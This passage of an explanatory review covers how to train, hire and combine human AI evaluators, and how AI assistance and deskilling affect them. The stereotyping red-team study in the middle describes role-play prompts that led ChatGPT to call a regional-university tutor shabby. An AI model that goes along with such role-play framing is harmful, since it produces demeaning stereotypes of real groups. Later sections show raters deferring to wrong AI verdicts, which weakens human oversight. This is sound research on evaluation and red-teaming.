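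Some evaluation tasks are quite consistent. A grader who checks whether a shop's chatbot states the refund period correctly repeats the same few steps every time. After a few hundred answers, a grader who was slow to learn the rules may be as good as one who understood them at once. Red-teaming is much less consistent, because developers repair the weaknesses that people find, so red-teamers keep needing new ideas. Ability should therefore matter for longer in red-teaming.

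Many tasks mix consistent and inconsistent work. Hannah, the tester from the pharmacy example, lists the warnings an answer needs before she reads it. Looking up each drug is consistent work, but deciding whether a user's kidney disease makes another warning necessary is less consistent. A manager could make more of the job consistent with checklists and a written severity standard that stays the same from month to month. If Ackerman is right, this should also reduce the advantage of the quickest learners.

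The theory concerns correlations, which can be misleading here, as they are in the dispute over practice and variance. If evaluators specialise as they gain experience, other differences between them grow, and the correlation between ability and performance falls even if more able people keep the same advantage. To show that the advantage itself has shrunk, researchers would also have to report the gap in scores between more and less able evaluators.

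General intelligence hardly predicted performance with faces even without practice, so Ackerman's theory also has little to explain there. It is unclear whether object recognition matters less as people practise.

### Does aptitude set a ceiling?

The strongest claim about aptitude is that some people will never become good evaluators, however good their training. The differences described above could reflect such a limit, but they could also arise because the scores are unreliable, because some people know more or try harder, or because people haven't trained for long enough.

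People's scores on the AI Face Test were similar a week later, so unreliable scores can't explain the differences between people on that test. They probably do account for much of the spread on Ivory and colleagues' voice test, and the estimates for crowdworkers who made only a few attacks must be very uncertain.

Prior knowledge is harder to rule out. Chow and colleagues found no link with experience of AI, but they measured that experience with seven self-report questions. Their object-recognition tests used invented figures, so familiarity probably doesn't explain those scores. With text, though, knowing the subject appears to help. Chein and colleagues' participants had an average d′ of 0.54 on general news and only 0.21 on science stories. Prior knowledge is also the most obvious explanation for the high scores in the cybersecurity contest.

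Motivation gets too little attention. In Dunn's study, the motivated comparison group outperformed the typical sample by about as much as the super-recognisers outperformed the motivated group. Effort could easily explain some of the motivated group's lead, but it may not explain all of it, because that group was also better than average to begin with.

Chow and colleagues' data allow an indirect test of whether effort alone explains the link between object recognition and judging AI faces. Their tests included very easy questions to catch people who weren't paying attention, and their main results leave out everyone who got one wrong. If effort explains the link, putting those people back should strengthen it, because careless people would do badly on both tests. Instead, according to the *Supplemental information*, including them lowered the estimated effect of object recognition from 0.49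 to 0.17 in the first group and from 0.40 to 0.36 in the second.

So carelessness doesn't seem to have created the link, though subtler differences in effort among people who passed every check could still have done so. The first estimate is also fragile, since the effect shrank by about two thirds even though the two analyses differed by only 32 of the 250 people.

None of these studies rules out short training as the explanation, because most involved no training. Chow and colleagues withheld feedback, Gauthier's participants learned on their own during a single test, and Anthropic's crowdworkers taught themselves. Judging how far people can get requires evidence from people who have trained for months, and nobody has followed AI evaluators for that long.

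People's scores on faces also seem to have been well below what was possible. When Chow and colleagues gave another 51 people unlimited time with the 60 pairs, they averaged 73% instead of 65%. The same pairs remained difficult, so extra time seems to have helped overall without changing what made the task hard. GPT-4o chose correctly on 56 of the 60 pairs (93%), so the images contained enough information for a much better result, although people may not be able to learn to use all of it.

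A trainer should rule out other explanations for a series of disappointing scores before concluding that someone has reached a ceiling. Suppose a grader has been stuck at 75% for six weeks while her colleagues continue to improve. The trainer should first give her a second test with new cases, in case the old one was unusually difficult, and watch her work to see whether she is using a poor method. Then the trainer could change the exercise, add explanations to the corrections, allow more time per case and ask whether she still sees any point in the work. If she makes no progress after several months of this, she may have reached her limit on that task with the training the organisation can offer. She could still be good at another task, and a better exercise might get her past 75%.

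## Choosing evaluators and combining their judgments

A team can train the people it already has. When it hires, it can also choose people who will probably do better, whether because of aptitude, knowledge or effort.

### What selection gains compared with training

The benefit of selection depends on how well a test predicts performance and how choosy the employer can afford to be:

expected gain = validity × average test score of those chosen.

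Validity is the correlation between people's test scores and their later performance on the job. The formula, which also underlies *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score*, measures the gain and the scores in standard deviations above the average applicant. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 20% of applicants average 1.40. With a validity of 0.4, hiring them gains

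0.4 × 1.40 = 0.56.

An employer who hired at random and then gave everyone a course with an effect of 0.5 standard deviations would do about as well. Nearly three quarters of the selected people would outperform the average applicant, compared with half of a random group. Hiring the top half would gain only 0.32 standard deviations, and hiring the top tenth would gain 0.70. An employer who must hire every applicant gains nothing from the test.

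If applicants' sensitivity (d′) has a standard deviation of 0.4, the gain of 0.56 standard deviations is worth about 0.22 in d′. The short courses on faces and texts raised d′ by between 0.2 and 0.7, so an hour of good corrections may help as much as turning away four applicants in five. The employer also has to test every applicant but train only those it hires. Selection doesn't create skill, so if another organisation would have hired the same people, the first employer gains skill that the other misses out on.

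The gains from selection and training add up when training helps the selected people as much as it would have helped the others. This seems to have happened in the face study by Gray and colleagues. Compared with untrained controls, d′ on single faces was 0.51 higher for untrained super-recognisers, 0.56 higher for trained controls, and 1.23 higher for trained super-recognisers. That last difference is slightly more than the sum of the other two, 1.07.

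The combined gain from selection and training is smaller when the test and the course cover the same skill. Suppose an employer picks people who already check for missing warnings, then sends them on a course that teaches this. If the course would raise an average applicant by 0.5 but these people by only 0.1, the employer gains a total of 0.66 instead of 1.06. Testing before training can also reject the wrong people, such as those who see the difference but have the labels reversed.

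### Which tests predict performance

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated how well common hiring methods predict job performance. A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compared the results with the estimates in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). The last column below applies the formula to the 2022 figures.

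| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Lower in one setting in ten than | Gain from hiring the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Scored questionnaire about a person's past | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
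| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.10 |

Most of the estimates fell, largely because earlier researchers had misapplied a standard correction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores vary less than the applicants' did, and the correlation between score and performance shrinks, so researchers adjust it upwards. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees who were hired on other grounds. These employees' scores usually varied almost as much as applicants' scores would, so the correlations needed little or no adjustment, but earlier researchers had made a large one. Oh, Le and Roth objected that scores can vary much less among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that this is possible, but think it implausible for the average study.

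The best selection methods are mostly specific to the job, and years of experience barely predict performance. This fits research on financial auditors, in which task knowledge explained performance better than general experience did.

None of this research was about AI evaluators, and the outcome it measured was overall job performance, which can include things like teamwork. A work sample with planted faults may be better at predicting how many faults a person later finds than at predicting a manager's overall opinion of them. The small lead that interviews have over work samples also shouldn't count for much. The validity of structured interviews ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, partly because some employers design them much better than others.

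Work samples and knowledge tests don't suit an employer who plans to hire beginners and train them. General ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people learn, and Sackett and colleagues still consider it the best available predictor where training is long and expensive. But they warn that nobody has yet rechecked the training results for the same error. A newer analysis of studies from this century puts the validity of general ability for predicting job performance at only 0.23.

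Ability tests also have a social drawback. In American data, Black and White people's average scores differ by 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests and by 0.23 in structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues calculated that six methods together have a validity of 0.61, which falls only to 0.56 when ability is left out of the combined score. An employer can therefore drop the ability test and lose little validity, provided it uses several other good methods.

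### A selection procedure

Suppose the company that employs Hannah, the tester of the pharmacy chatbot, has 20 applicants for four similar jobs. It begins with a work sample. Each applicant judges 40 answers, half of which contain a fault planted by a pharmacist, and explains what is wrong with each faulty one. Applicants may use a reference book, as they would at work, and the company tells them how bad it considers a false alarm. They then spend an hour trying to make an old version of the chatbot fail. The company already knows this version's weaknesses, so it can count how many each applicant finds. Finally, applicants write a report on one finding. The company scores the three parts separately because it may need one person who recognises faults and another who can get the chatbot to produce them.

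The best eight applicants come to a structured interview. Two interviewers ask everyone the same questions, such as when they were last sure of a judgment that turned out to be wrong. Each interviewer scores every answer against written examples of good and poor answers before they compare scores. Unstructured interviews, in which interviewers discuss whatever comes up, predict performance less than half as well.

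Six applicants then get a two-week paid trial. A test shows how well people do when they try hard for an hour. Sackett and colleagues distinguish this maximum performance from typical performance, which also depends on how much effort people usually make. During the trial, the company plants faults in each day's ordinary work and tells the applicants it will. They will still try harder than usual, but that is difficult to keep up for two weeks.

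The evidence on job tryouts is old and indirect. In *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, Hunter and Hunter (1984) estimated how much the American government would lose each year if it replaced ability tests with another method when filling entry-level jobs. It would lose the least with job tryouts, $3.12 billion, and the most with hiring by age, $15.89 billion. These amounts are out of date because they assume that ability tests have a validity of 0.53.

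Before the new testers start, the company writes down how well it expects each one to do. Six months later it tests them on new planted faults and compares the results with its predictions. Kahneman's confident assessments of officer candidates failed a check like this. The company might find that the work sample predicted who did well and that the interview did not improve the predictions.

### Small trials and narrow pools

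On a test of 20 faulty and 20 sound answers, some of the top scorers will have been lucky. If the applicants' true d′ has a standard deviation of 0.4, the top-scoring fifth will appear to be about 0.84 above average, but their real lead will be only about 0.37. With 160 answers, the real lead would be 0.49. Few applicants will sit through that many, so the company could give everyone the short test and then give more answers to those who do well.

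The final check is even more vulnerable to small numbers, and the people hired also vary less in their test scores than the applicants did. Sackett and colleagues show that if an employer hires only the top half on a test, the standard deviation of the scores falls to 60% of its value among all applicants. Hiring the top fifth reduces it to about 47%. A test with a validity of 0.4 among all applicants would then have a correlation of only about 0.2 with performance among those hired. If the company had 20 such hires and found this correlation, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.27 to 0.59, so the test could be worthless or excellent. The company would need to follow more than 190 hires to have an 80% chance of showing that the test predicts performance at all.

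The company can get an answer sooner by giving the test to testers it hired on other grounds. Their scores should vary nearly as much as applicants' do, so about 47 people would be enough. The main drawback is that existing staff have less reason to try hard. Smaller organisations could pool their results if they used the same test.

Selection also helps less when applicants have similar skills. The formula gives the gain in standard deviations of the applicants' performance. If everyone who applies took the same security course and their skills vary half as much as those of a mixed group, each standard deviation represents half as much improvement. The test will probably predict their performance less well too. People who learned from the same teachers may also overlook the same faults, however good each of them is.

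### Choosing people who know a harm

The most useful evaluator for some faults may be someone who has experienced the harm they cause. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on these universities, and the word for them, *jibangdae*, is derogatory. This prejudice is easy to overlook because people can tell themselves that a degree measures effort and ability.

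After a 20-minute introduction, participants had 45 minutes to try to make a language model stereotype people like them. Most attacked ChatGPT. They could adapt prompt templates, such as one that asked the model to play a prejudiced character. Most people's first attempts failed, but they improved quickly after their first success.

One participant, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He asked the model to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then talks about the tutor to a friend. In that role, the model called the tutor shabby and said he lacked confidence, details that were not in the prompt. Someone without his experience might well not have thought of the scenario.

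The participants made 82 attempts and judged that 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The 63% success rate is hard to interpret because participants decided for themselves what was harmful. For example, they often counted an answer as harmful if it described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Another judge might accept such an answer, and it isn't obvious who would be right.

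The study also had no comparison group. Nobody from a Seoul university tried the same task, so the study can't show that participants' experience made them more successful. To find out, researchers could give both groups the same task, mix up the conversations and have judges from both backgrounds rate them without knowing whose they were. The interviews do show that participants built attacks from things they had experienced, witnessed or worried about.

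The work was unpleasant. Participants' distress rose by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, a large effect, and their negative feelings rose by about as much. They became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group, although their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future would go badly. One man who failed every attempt was ashamed of having tried to make a machine call him inferior.

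The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from the stereotypes and how much from 45 minutes of demanding work. But the researchers had excluded applicants with certain symptoms of trauma, so an unscreened group might have been more distressed. The participants could also stop at any time with full pay, and they had a rest and a debriefing afterwards. Still, 14 said the session was too short, and some were proud of helping to protect others.

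Knowledge of a harm is a good reason to invite someone onto a team, but employers shouldn't assume that every member of a group has that knowledge or wants to use it in this work. They should let people choose their topics and give them other work if they decide to stop. If a team relies on one person for everything to do with a particular prejudice, that person will have to see all the material about it.

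### Several people judging the same answer

A team can outperform its members if several people judge each case independently and the majority decides. Five judges who are each right with probability p will reach the right verdict with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 32% of the time. Voting makes judges who are usually right more accurate and judges who are usually wrong less accurate. Gray and colleagues' untrained controls were right on about 41% of single faces, so they would probably need training before voting would help.

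Combining judgments helps considerably when faults are rare. With 20 faulty cases in 1,000, only 7.5% of Judge A's alarms were right. A majority vote of five judges like A, each right on 80% of both faulty and sound cases, would catch about 19 faults and raise about 57 false alarms, so about a quarter of the alarms would be right. The five judges' joint d′ would be about 3.1, far higher than after any of the short courses.

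If five people each read all 1,000 cases, the team does 5,000 readings. It takes fewer readings to have one person read every case and show only the flagged ones to the other four. If a case counts as faulty when at least three of the five flag it, the team needs about 1,850 readings and catches about 16 faults, and 31% of the cases it counts as faulty really are. The drawback is that nobody rechecks the cases the first reader doesn't flag.

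All these figures assume that the judges' errors are independent. If the judges share a blind spot, they will often be wrong together. Suppose four cases in ten have a misleading feature that fools most people. Each judge is right 30% of the time on those cases and 80% of the time on the other six, which makes 60% overall. A majority vote of five such judges would be right 63% of the time, compared with 68% if each judge had a 60% chance of being right on every case. A crowd of thousands would be back at 60%, because it would get all the misleading cases wrong and all the others right.

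Two studies of AI-generated faces reached different conclusions about pooling judgments. In one of them, *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces* (2024), Kramer and Cartledge found that larger groups did better, and they described the improvement as comparable with what training had achieved in earlier research. Averaging one person's answers from two rounds helped little, presumably because people mostly repeat their own mistakes.

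*Too good to be true* compared super-recognisers with a comparison group at spotting AI-generated faces. Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, reports that individual super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the comparison group 50.7%. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers significantly improved accuracy, but combining the comparison group's answers made no difference.

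Both studies used faces from StyleGAN2, so a newer generator can't explain the conflict. But the second team had removed images with obvious flaws, which may have eliminated the clues that made combining judgments useful in the first study. If the comparison group was mostly guessing, its votes contained almost no information. Combining the votes of even five independent judges, each 50.7% accurate, would give only about 51% accuracy.

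Another possible explanation is that people in the comparison group shared a mistake. They often assumed that older-looking faces were real. This rule is wrong about some faces, and adding more people who follow it won't correct those errors. Super-recognisers tended to judge very average faces to be artificial, which is a valid clue, so combining their votes reinforced it. The individual votes could help distinguish the two explanations, because people who were guessing would split roughly evenly on every face, while people who shared a mistake would often agree on the wrong answer.

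The "surprisingly popular" voting rule can sometimes overcome a mistaken majority. Each judge gives a verdict and predicts how many others will agree with it. The winner is the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. If 60% of judges call a face real but the group expected 80% to do so, "generated" wins because it got 40% of the votes and was expected to get only 20%. This works if the people who know the answer also know that most others will get it wrong. In Kramer and Cartledge's study, a simple majority did best in small groups, but the surprisingly popular answer did better in larger ones.

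For most evaluation teams, a simple majority vote is therefore a sensible start. Kramer and Javorková (2025), in *Face matching as a majority*, also found it the best rule in three tests where people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Giving extra weight to confident judges is risky unless their confidence has tracked their accuracy on cases with known answers. In Dolan's report, confidence tracked accuracy for the super-recognisers but not for the comparison group. Majority votes by skilled judges can be very accurate, as they were for Russell and colleagues' five experts on AI-written articles. Groups of ordinary people can also do well on some tasks. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021) cites research in which ordinary people's averaged ratings of news articles were comparable to those of professional fact-checkers.

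Whichever rule a team uses, its members should record their verdicts before they talk. The manager can then check for shared errors by counting the planted faults that more than one member missed. If each of two judges misses 20% of the faults and their errors are independent, both will miss about 4%. If they instead miss the same 15%, the second judge adds very little.

### Several people searching for faults

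Searching for faults is different because a single success can be enough. If n people search independently and each finds a given fault with probability p, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten people search independently and each has a 10% chance of finding a fault, at least one of them will find it about 65% of the time, but a majority almost never will. A success rate that would disqualify someone as a judge may therefore be acceptable when the task is to search for faults.

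Shared blind spots also reduce this result. Suppose all ten searchers use similar methods, so that each has a 20% chance of finding any fault of a familiar kind and no chance of finding the others. If half of the faults are familiar, each person still finds 10% on average, but the team finds only 45%. Even a thousand such people would find no more than 50%.

Suppose the team can replace one of its ten evaluators with one of two candidates. The first is twice as good as the others at finding familiar faults. The second never finds familiar faults but has a 20% chance of finding each unfamiliar one.

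| Team | Average success of the tenth member | Faults the team finds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten similar searchers | 10% | 45% |
| Nine, plus the stronger searcher of the same kind | 20% | 46% |
| Nine, plus the searcher with different knowledge | 10% | 53% |

A ranking by average success would put the first candidate well ahead, but the second helps the team far more. An employer can look for people like the second by recording which planted faults each applicant finds, as well as how many. Once a team has one excellent searcher, its next hire should depend partly on what that person misses.

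The overlap between two searchers' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain unfound. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, including 6 (30%) of the first searcher's 20. If the second searcher also found 30% of all the faults, there are about 15 / 0.3 = 50, of which the two have found 29. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. If the searchers share a blind spot, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low. They must also search separately, because someone who has read a colleague's notes will find many of the same faults.

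A team could have everyone search alone for the first few days and then share notes, so that people can build on each other's discoveries.

Deciding by simple vote whether each finding is a real fault can undo the benefit of having different people on the team. Suppose a pharmacist reports that an answer omits a dangerous interaction, and four colleagues with no medical training see nothing wrong. The team should probably accept her judgment. Disagreements about stereotypes may be harder to settle. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of the targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. When one person disagrees with the rest, the team should ask why and check the reason where it can, for instance in a reference book or with someone else who has the same knowledge.

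## AI assistance, and keeping skill current as systems change

AI assistants now suggest attacks, flag possible faults and draft reports for evaluators. A person who uses one may find more faults that day without becoming a better evaluator.

### Beginners with an AI assistant

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students from one American university course to find failures in a shopping chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5. The students, whom the paper calls auditors, were mostly doing red-teaming, and most had never done it before.

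Each student had 12 minutes with AI assistance and 12 minutes without. Thirty-five began without it and 36 with it, so any general benefit of going second should largely cancel out. In the assisted session, one program suggested attacks, another (the Detector) flagged possible failures in the finished conversation, and a third drafted the report.

The students' average attack success rate was 4.0% without assistance and 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with the assistant, six did worse, and 35 had no success in either session. Students made only about eight attempts each in total, so even if all 71 had been equally good, about 28 would have had no success by chance. The result therefore doesn't show that the assistant was useless to half of them.

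Students also tried more kinds of attack with assistance, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. But the group as a whole had covered every kind on the researchers' list without help, so a lone tester may gain more variety from such an assistant than a large team would. Six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one noticed that their own prompts had begun to resemble the AI's.

Attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when assistance was available and 4.4% when it wasn't. Several students felt they had picked up ideas from the suggestions, but Park and colleagues warn that this comparison does not show that they learned. The suggestions were still on the screen, and the 12.9% comes from only the 38 students who chose to write some of their own attacks. A fairer comparison would be between the unaided sessions of the 36 students who had already used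 the assistant and those of the 35 who hadn't. But there were only 11 successes across all unaided attempts, so this comparison could detect only a very large difference.

The success rates are uncertain because each student decided whether an attack had worked, and in the assisted session they could see the Detector's output when deciding. Suppose attacks truly succeeded 4% of the time in both sessions and students recognised 90% of these successes. If the Detector's warnings led them to count 11% of failed attacks as successes, instead of almost none, the recorded rate would still rise from about 4% to 14%. Experts could determine how much of the increase was real by judging the conversations without knowing which session each came from.

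### Agreeing with the assistant

The Detector flagged 275 of the 310 attempts in the assisted session. Students entered the same failure category as the Detector on 96% of the flagged attempts, and the same severity on 81%. They saw the Detector's answer before giving their own, so the agreement could mean that the Detector was accurate or that students copied its answers, including wrong ones.

The students didn't seem to believe all the warnings. They counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful, so they judged at least 224 of the flagged attempts unsuccessful. Some complained that the Detector flagged harmless answers. So a matching category may show little more than that a student left a suggested label unchanged.

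Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. The reports had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 for unaided ones, but one student admitted to spending little time thinking about them. Accepting a good draft is sensible when time is short, but it removes most of the practice in writing reports, a skill that many participants at DEF CON lacked.

### Better with the tool, or better at the job

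To find out whether an assistant teaches people anything, an organiser has to take it away. The organiser randomly assigns some evaluators to practise with the assistant and others to practise on the same cases, for the same time, without it. Then everyone judges new cases unaided. The sensitivity scores (d′) might look like this:

| | Before, unaided | During practice | Afterwards, unaided, new cases |
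|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with the assistant | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Practised without it | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

In this invented example, people perform much better while they use the assistant, but they learn less than the control group. Without that group, the organiser would see a small improvement from 1.0 to 1.1 and might conclude that practising with the assistant was worthwhile.

Two studies tested lay people after taking the AI assistant away, though neither can replace this experiment. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people discussed news pictures and headlines with an AI system. Their accuracy at telling real items from fake ones rose from about 60% to 90% during the discussions, then returned to 60% on new items without the AI.

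In a longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people took part in repeated sessions over a month. The AI searched the web for each story and tried to persuade people of the right answer. Accuracy rose by 21% during the assisted sessions, but accuracy on the unaided tests that followed fell by 15.3% between the start and week 4.

The decline may not mean people lost a skill. Everyone in the study talked to the AI, so boredom or harder items could have caused the decline. Each unaided test also had only four new items per person. People's first guesses about new items, before they discussed them with the AI, didn't change significantly over the month, but they should have become worse if skill had faded. People may judge less carefully just after a session in which the AI did most of the judging.

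Simple corrections helped the Czech speakers who judged AI-written texts, which makes it more surprising that people learned so little here. This may be because a web search can show whether one story is true without teaching people a sign to look for in the next.

### When the assistant is wrong

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls it rater assistance when an AI points out flaws in an output or does part of the rating for a human judge. The judge adds most on cases the AI gets wrong, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of this assistance.

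Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid online raters. The 3,957 items included plans by AI agents that might be unsafe and conversations in which a model might be deceiving someone. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right on 62.5% of items, and the AI model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The raters and Sonnet made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

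Other raters had help from one of two assistants. One listed up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons. The other divided the task into smaller questions and answered most of them itself. The raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the list and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on items that the AI model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the list and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions.

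In a set of 1,000 such items, Sonnet would make about 347 mistakes. Unaided raters would be right on 127 of those items, but raters with the list would be right on only about 71. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because raters also agreed with the AI more often when it was right. Their accuracy on unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one assistant and 84.9% with the other, while their accuracy on safe plans rose, so at least part of the effect was that raters were more willing to say "safe".

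Raters often missed the right answer even when it was on the list. On two of the tests, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. The list had at most three answers, so random choice would have been right at least a third of the time. Raters couldn't see which answer was the AI's top one, so presumably the wrong answers themselves convinced them.

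Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, which don't establish that the assistance caused the changes. On some factual tasks, the assistants also lacked the web search that the AI model in the comparison had. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. When people saw two suggested answers on questions where the AI was unsure, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. They improved mainly by adopting its correct suggestions and did not become good at overruling its errors.

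Showing people the case for both sides may help them catch an AI's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions that an early version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew the model was usually right. Some of them read its arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. They had no overall advantage, but they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people checked the model's long answers online and became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

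A team can protect its independent judgments by having evaluators record a verdict before they see the AI's. The final verdict may not be better, but the manager can compare it with the first and see whether people abandon right answers more often than wrong ones. Letting the AI choose which cases go to a human is less promising. When Xu and colleagues tried this, they gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, because the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

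### Losing a skill through reliance

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by relying on AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others.

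The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the system arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had about 28 years of experience on average. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI markings become less focused when they search without them.

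There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for people on waiting lists. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questions in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Centres that had found the most adenomas before the change saw the largest falls, perhaps partly because their earlier results were lucky.

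Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than the rate before they had it. A heavier workload or different patients would lower detection both with and without AI, but so would doctors becoming less attentive if the AI only partly made up for it. We therefore can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. They recorded the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

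| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their later performance was no better than at the start after adjustment for differences between patients, although the unadjusted figure, 36.3%, was higher. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly, but the results are consistent with a fall from about 28% to 23%.

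Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Such a decline would reflect a temporary habit rather than a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

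Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn to other parts. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if nobody keeps the skill needed when the tool fails. Losing skill probably matters more for AI evaluators than for doctors, because an evaluator's job is to find AI's mistakes. An AI assistant that resembles the system under test may miss the same faults that system misses.

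### Why trained cues expire

Evaluators who keep practising can still fall behind when the systems change. Suppose a strange reflection appears in 60% of AI-generated portraits and 5% of real photographs. An evaluator who labels every portrait with that reflection as AI-generated has a d′ of 1.9. If a new generator produces the flaw in only 8% of its portraits, the same evaluator catches just 8% of them while still wrongly flagging 5% of real photographs, and their d′ falls to about 0.2.

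Visible flaws tend to disappear because developers fix them to make output more realistic. A writer can also tell a language model to avoid its usual phrases. For example, an expert who took slang and contractions as signs of a human author mistook o1-pro's writing for a person's.

A short test can reveal the problem if it uses output from the new system. The reflection would once have appeared in about 12 of 20 new fake portraits, but it now appears in one or two. Scores on old test pictures would not fall, so an organisation that never replaces the pictures could go on certifying a useless skill.

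Methods of checking an answer usually stay useful longer than visible signs of error. Hannah can look up a drug interaction whichever model wrote the answer. Attacks stop working sooner, whether a red-teamer or an AI assistant proposes them. Four practitioners who evaluate AI in online retail told Park and colleagues what they would need from such an assistant, and some wanted to know when its attack strategies had last been updated. If attacks start failing more often, the chatbot may have become safer, or the attacks may be out of date.

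### When nobody can check the answer

All of these remedies depend on somebody knowing the right answer. As AI systems produce longer and harder work, the expert who supplies the corrections may not know it either.

Suppose 30 of 100 long mathematical proofs contain a serious error, and a panel of experts finds only 10 of the errors. A trainee who learns to always agree with the panel will get full marks and still miss 20 faulty proofs. Practice with this feedback would teach people to accept the kinds of error the panel misses. As with the FrontierMath problems, later review may show that even careful experts missed many errors.

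Checking only part of the work doesn't solve this. If one wrong step in a chain of 500 ruins the conclusion, someone who checks 50 steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. The evaluator should therefore report which parts they checked and which they didn't, and avoid calling all of the work correct.

People may find it easier to judge a criticism of an answer than to produce the answer. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on exam questions that AI answered more accurately than the human participants. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, a small AI model got 46.1% right. People who criticised its answers reached 53.1% accuracy. People who judged the AI's own criticisms reached 56.3%, 8.6 points higher than the criticisms themselves.

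This result is encouraging, but the questions had known answers, and 56% is far too low to rely on. The result also doesn't show what happens when a much more capable system produces a persuasive but false criticism.

Other hopeful results may not last. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. They also cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that when the AI was better than the people, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone.

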